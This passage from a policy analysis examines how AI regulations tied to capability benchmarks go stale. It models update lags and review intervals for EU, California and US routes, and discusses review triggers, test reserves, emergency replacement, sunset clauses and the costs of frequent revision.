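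The next table applies the formula to real routes. The official lags come from the earlier comparison that started on 1 January 2027, and the one-month lag for developers is an assumption. The review intervals come from SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, except the EU's 12 months, which is also an assumption.

| Route | Review interval (T) | Update lag (D) | Stale if L = 12 | Stale if L = 18 | Stale if L = 24 |
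|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own framework | 12 months | 1 month | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| EU delegated act | 12 months | 7–10 months | 58–83% | 8–33% | 0% |
| California statute | 12 months | 12 months | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| US federal rule with a 180-day wait | 24 months | 15 months | 100% | 88% | 63% |

The official rows are optimistic because they allow no time for disagreement over the new test or for delay before work starts. The European Commission let more than ten months pass without proposing a new compute threshold. If it delayed a new test by ten months, the EU's share for an 18-month test would rise from 8–33 percent to 92–100 percent. A harmonised standard that took as long as the first one for high-risk systems, about 41 months, would be stale from the start in every column.

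A law avoids outdated tests altogether if the time between reviews is no longer than the time a test stays useful minus the time it takes to revise it. For a test that stays useful for 18 months, the EU would need a review every 8 to 11 months, California every six months, and the US agency every three months.

Shortening the lag before a new test takes effect usually helps more than adding reviews. If a test stays useful for 18 months, the lag is 15 months and reviews are yearly, the law relies on a stale test 75 percent of the time. Reviewing every six months cuts this to 50 percent, while halving the lag and keeping yearly reviews cuts it to about 13 percent. If the lag is as long as the test's useful life, the law always relies on a stale test, however frequent the reviews.

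Planning around the average lifespan of a test would also be a mistake. Suppose half the tests last 12 months and half last 24, for an average of 18. With yearly reviews and a ten-month lag, the 12-month tests are stale 83 percent of the time and the 24-month tests never are, which averages 42 percent. If every test lasted exactly 18 months, the formula would give 33 percent. The longer-lasting tests don't fully offset the shorter-lived ones because the share of time a test is stale can't fall below zero.

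The formula is limited because it assumes that a test becomes outdated all at once and that each review produces a suitable replacement. It also doesn't account for tests that were faulty from the start.

### Calendar reviews and triggers

With fixed review dates, developers know when a test might change, and an agency that must publish a decision can't ignore the subject. But AI progress doesn't follow a fixed schedule. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on Tier 4, an especially difficult part of FrontierMath, as recently as early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Fable 5 reached 88 percent by June. An agency that checked Anthropic's models every January would have seen a very hard test in 2026 and, by 2027, one that for months had been able to measure little further progress.

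The alternative is to have specific events trigger a review. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers, when they design a test, write procedures for revising, expanding or retiring it. A law could also set procedures in advance, requiring a review when several models score highly, when there is evidence that answers have leaked, or when an audit finds many faulty questions.

A score trigger has to go off early because the agency needs time to revise the test. If revision takes D months and the trigger goes off W months before the test stops being useful, the law relies on a stale test for D − W months, or not at all if W is at least D. Suppose the trigger is a best score of 70 percent and the test stops being useful at 90. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose by about 40 points in the 16 or 17 months to mid-2026. At that pace, the trigger would give eight or nine months'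 warning, nearly enough for the slower version of an EU delegated act. On Tier 4, Anthropic's models went from 10 to 88 percent in about half a year, so the same trigger might have given only a few weeks' warning.

The saturation rule that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed would take effect too late even for GPQA-diamond, a test on which scores rose more slowly, since Vals AI archived it before its scores met the rule. A trigger for starting a review can safely be much looser than a rule for dropping a test, because a false alarm leads at worst to an unnecessary review.

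Leaks and faulty questions don't show up in the scores, so somebody has to look for them. Mathematicians wrote and vetted every FrontierMath problem, but on 11 May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported a new edition with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42 percent of the original 350.

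If all those problems had rejected correct answers, as the flawed ones in SWE-bench Verified did, a model that solved every problem in the original test would have scored only 58 percent. Outsiders would have struggled to notice, because only 12 problems in the current edition are public. An agency should therefore audit a test before adopting it and again at set intervals. AI tools now make audits much easier, although Epoch AI still had people check what the tools flagged.

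A developer could also withhold a score that would set off a trigger, or dispute whether a leak is serious enough to set one off. It is safer for a trigger to open a review than to replace the test automatically. The agency would then decide whether to replace the test and give its reasons. A fixed review date would cover cases where no trigger goes off. Outside researchers could also start a review, through a petition like the one Bremer proposed for updating incorporated standards.

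### China's test question banks

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), China's generative AI safety standard, suggests that providers update their tests continuously, but it sets no interval in weeks or months. The standard, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. As an example of a measure that providers may adopt for model training, it describes a bank of test questions that could make the model produce risky output. Providers would keep "continuously updating" the bank and retest the model after improving, updating or upgrading it.

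The standard tests content safety rather than capability. It requires at least 90 percent of a sample of the model's output to be free of 31 listed safety risks. Saturation is harmless here because the regulator wants every model to score well and does not need to rank the best ones. The questions still need updating as people find new ways to draw out forbidden content.

A law that only required a capability test to be revised "continuously" would be weak. A test provider could add two questions a year and claim to have complied, and a developer couldn't tell which version of the question bank would count when it released its model. A better rule would let the agency add questions at any time but require it to publish numbered editions on fixed dates, with only the current edition having legal effect.

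### Emergency replacement and a reserve of tests

Some faults can't wait for a normal review. If the answers to a biology test leak, an agency should be able to withdraw the affected questions within days and rescore the models. Epoch AI published a corrected edition of FrontierMath about a month after announcing the errors, so a month is a realistic target for a larger repair. US agencies can skip public comment when they have "good cause", but they have to justify doing so, and courts read the exception narrowly.

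An emergency power needs limits, or an agency could use it for ordinary changes. It should cover leaks and faulty questions, but not changes to the required level of ability. Any change made under it should expire after, say, six months unless the agency confirms it through the normal process. Developers and the public could then object before a hurried repair became permanent.

The agency also needs replacement tests ready. It could keep a reserve of tests that it has already audited, put through public comment and linked to the current one. The regulation would list fixed editions of these tests with their pass marks, and the agency would activate one by notice. Most of the delay in updating would then occur before a replacement is needed. If activation took one month, a test that stays useful for 18 months would never be stale under yearly reviews, the same as under a developer's own framework.

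Many candidate tests are available. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that the group had started tracking nine more benchmarks one month and another 13 the next, including some on cybersecurity and research-level physics. The ARC-AGI series is close to a working reserve of tests. When Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder ARC-AGI-3 already existed, and the model scored 30.2 percent on it. ARC Prize therefore had results from the same model on both, which an agency would need to link the two tests.

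But tests can also become outdated before they are released. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI has been building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must recreate a program without seeing its source code. He expected it to be very hard, but models had already saturated many of its early tasks by the time it came out. The makers can partly address this by adding larger programs, since the benchmark's design allows for programs from a few lines to potentially tens of millions. Even so, his best guess was that models would manage programs of about 100,000 lines if they had a large enough budget of text to work with.

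A reserve should also contain different kinds of tests. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old recipe for benchmarks as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do in a few hours. It calls this recipe obsolete and suggests giving up at least one of these features or setting tasks beyond human experts. For example, Epoch AI's staff laid out the pieces of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the manual first used each piece. The best models scored around 40 percent. If every test in a reserve followed the old recipe, one advance in reasoning could make them all too easy at once.

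The newer kinds of test suit legal use less well. When experts have to judge an article or a piece of research, two panels can disagree, which gives a developer more grounds to contest the result. Solutions to unsolved mathematics problems are easier to check, but they provide little evidence about whether a model meets a legal threshold set at the level of an experienced chemist. As models improve, agencies may have to choose between tests that are easy to grade and tests that are still informative.

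### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a legal provision on a set date unless somebody renews it. If an agency does nothing, an old test normally stays in force, but a test with a sunset clause expires.

If an expiry clause ends the duty along with the test, a developer that dislikes audits can avoid them by delaying the replacement test. It could file long objections, sue, or persuade one chamber of a legislature to wait. When Virginia's facial recognition act expired, for example, its NIST test lapsed too.

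A safer approach is to let only the test expire and have a default replace it. A law might provide that the 2027 edition of the Chemistry Test lapses after 18 months and that a training compute threshold applies until the agency adopts a new test. The threshold would be cruder, but it would keep the models trained with the most compute covered. It would also give developers of large but harmless models a reason to want a new test quickly.

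The expiry date has to leave enough time to replace the test. If a federal rule takes 15 months and the test expires after 18, the agency has three months to notice that it needs a replacement and choose one. A reserve would help here too, because without one, a law with a short sunset clause will almost certainly spend long periods on its default.

### What frequent revision costs

Each revision takes skilled work. The podcast's host said some benchmarks now cost millions of dollars to build. More money can speed up some of the work, for example by hiring more mathematicians to write problems, but Burnham reviews every problem for one of Epoch AI's benchmarks himself, which limits the pace. Adamczewski was the main experienced engineer on MirrorCode and thought the project would have gone much faster with three. He guessed that AI tools doubled his speed but stressed that he was very uncertain.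 An agency that revised ten tests twice a year would compete with AI developers for the same people.

Changing how a test is run can also make old results out of date. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the tools, environments and text limits that it used for SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose significantly even though the 484 problems it uses stayed the same, so it retested key models, and its default chart now leaves out earlier results. This is an inconvenience for a research group, but an agency would have to decide whether a model below the threshold under the old set-up now needed an audit. Running both versions side by side for one review period would show how many models the change affects, but each model would have to be tested twice.

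Every review is also a chance to lobby, as France and Germany did over the EU's compute threshold. A review every six months would give companies and governments four chances in two years, compared with one for a biennial review. Large developers can afford to take part each time, while researchers and campaign groups often can't. Companies may also be involved in the candidate tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so a regulator that adopted the benchmark would have to explain this to OpenAI's rivals. There would be less to lobby for if routine reviews only checked whether the test still works and the legislature set the level of ability.

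Finally, frequent replacement can gradually move the legal threshold. In the earlier linking example, the law required 90 percent on the old test, but because of the margin of error, the new mark could correspond to anything from 87 to 92 percent. If each link has an independent error of that size, four links in a row double the error and widen the range on the original test to 83 to 94 percent. Replacing the test every six months would produce four links in two years, while replacing it yearly would produce two, with a range of 85 to 93 percent. An agency could correct the drift by having experienced chemists take every third or fourth edition and setting the mark from their results instead of linking from the previous test.
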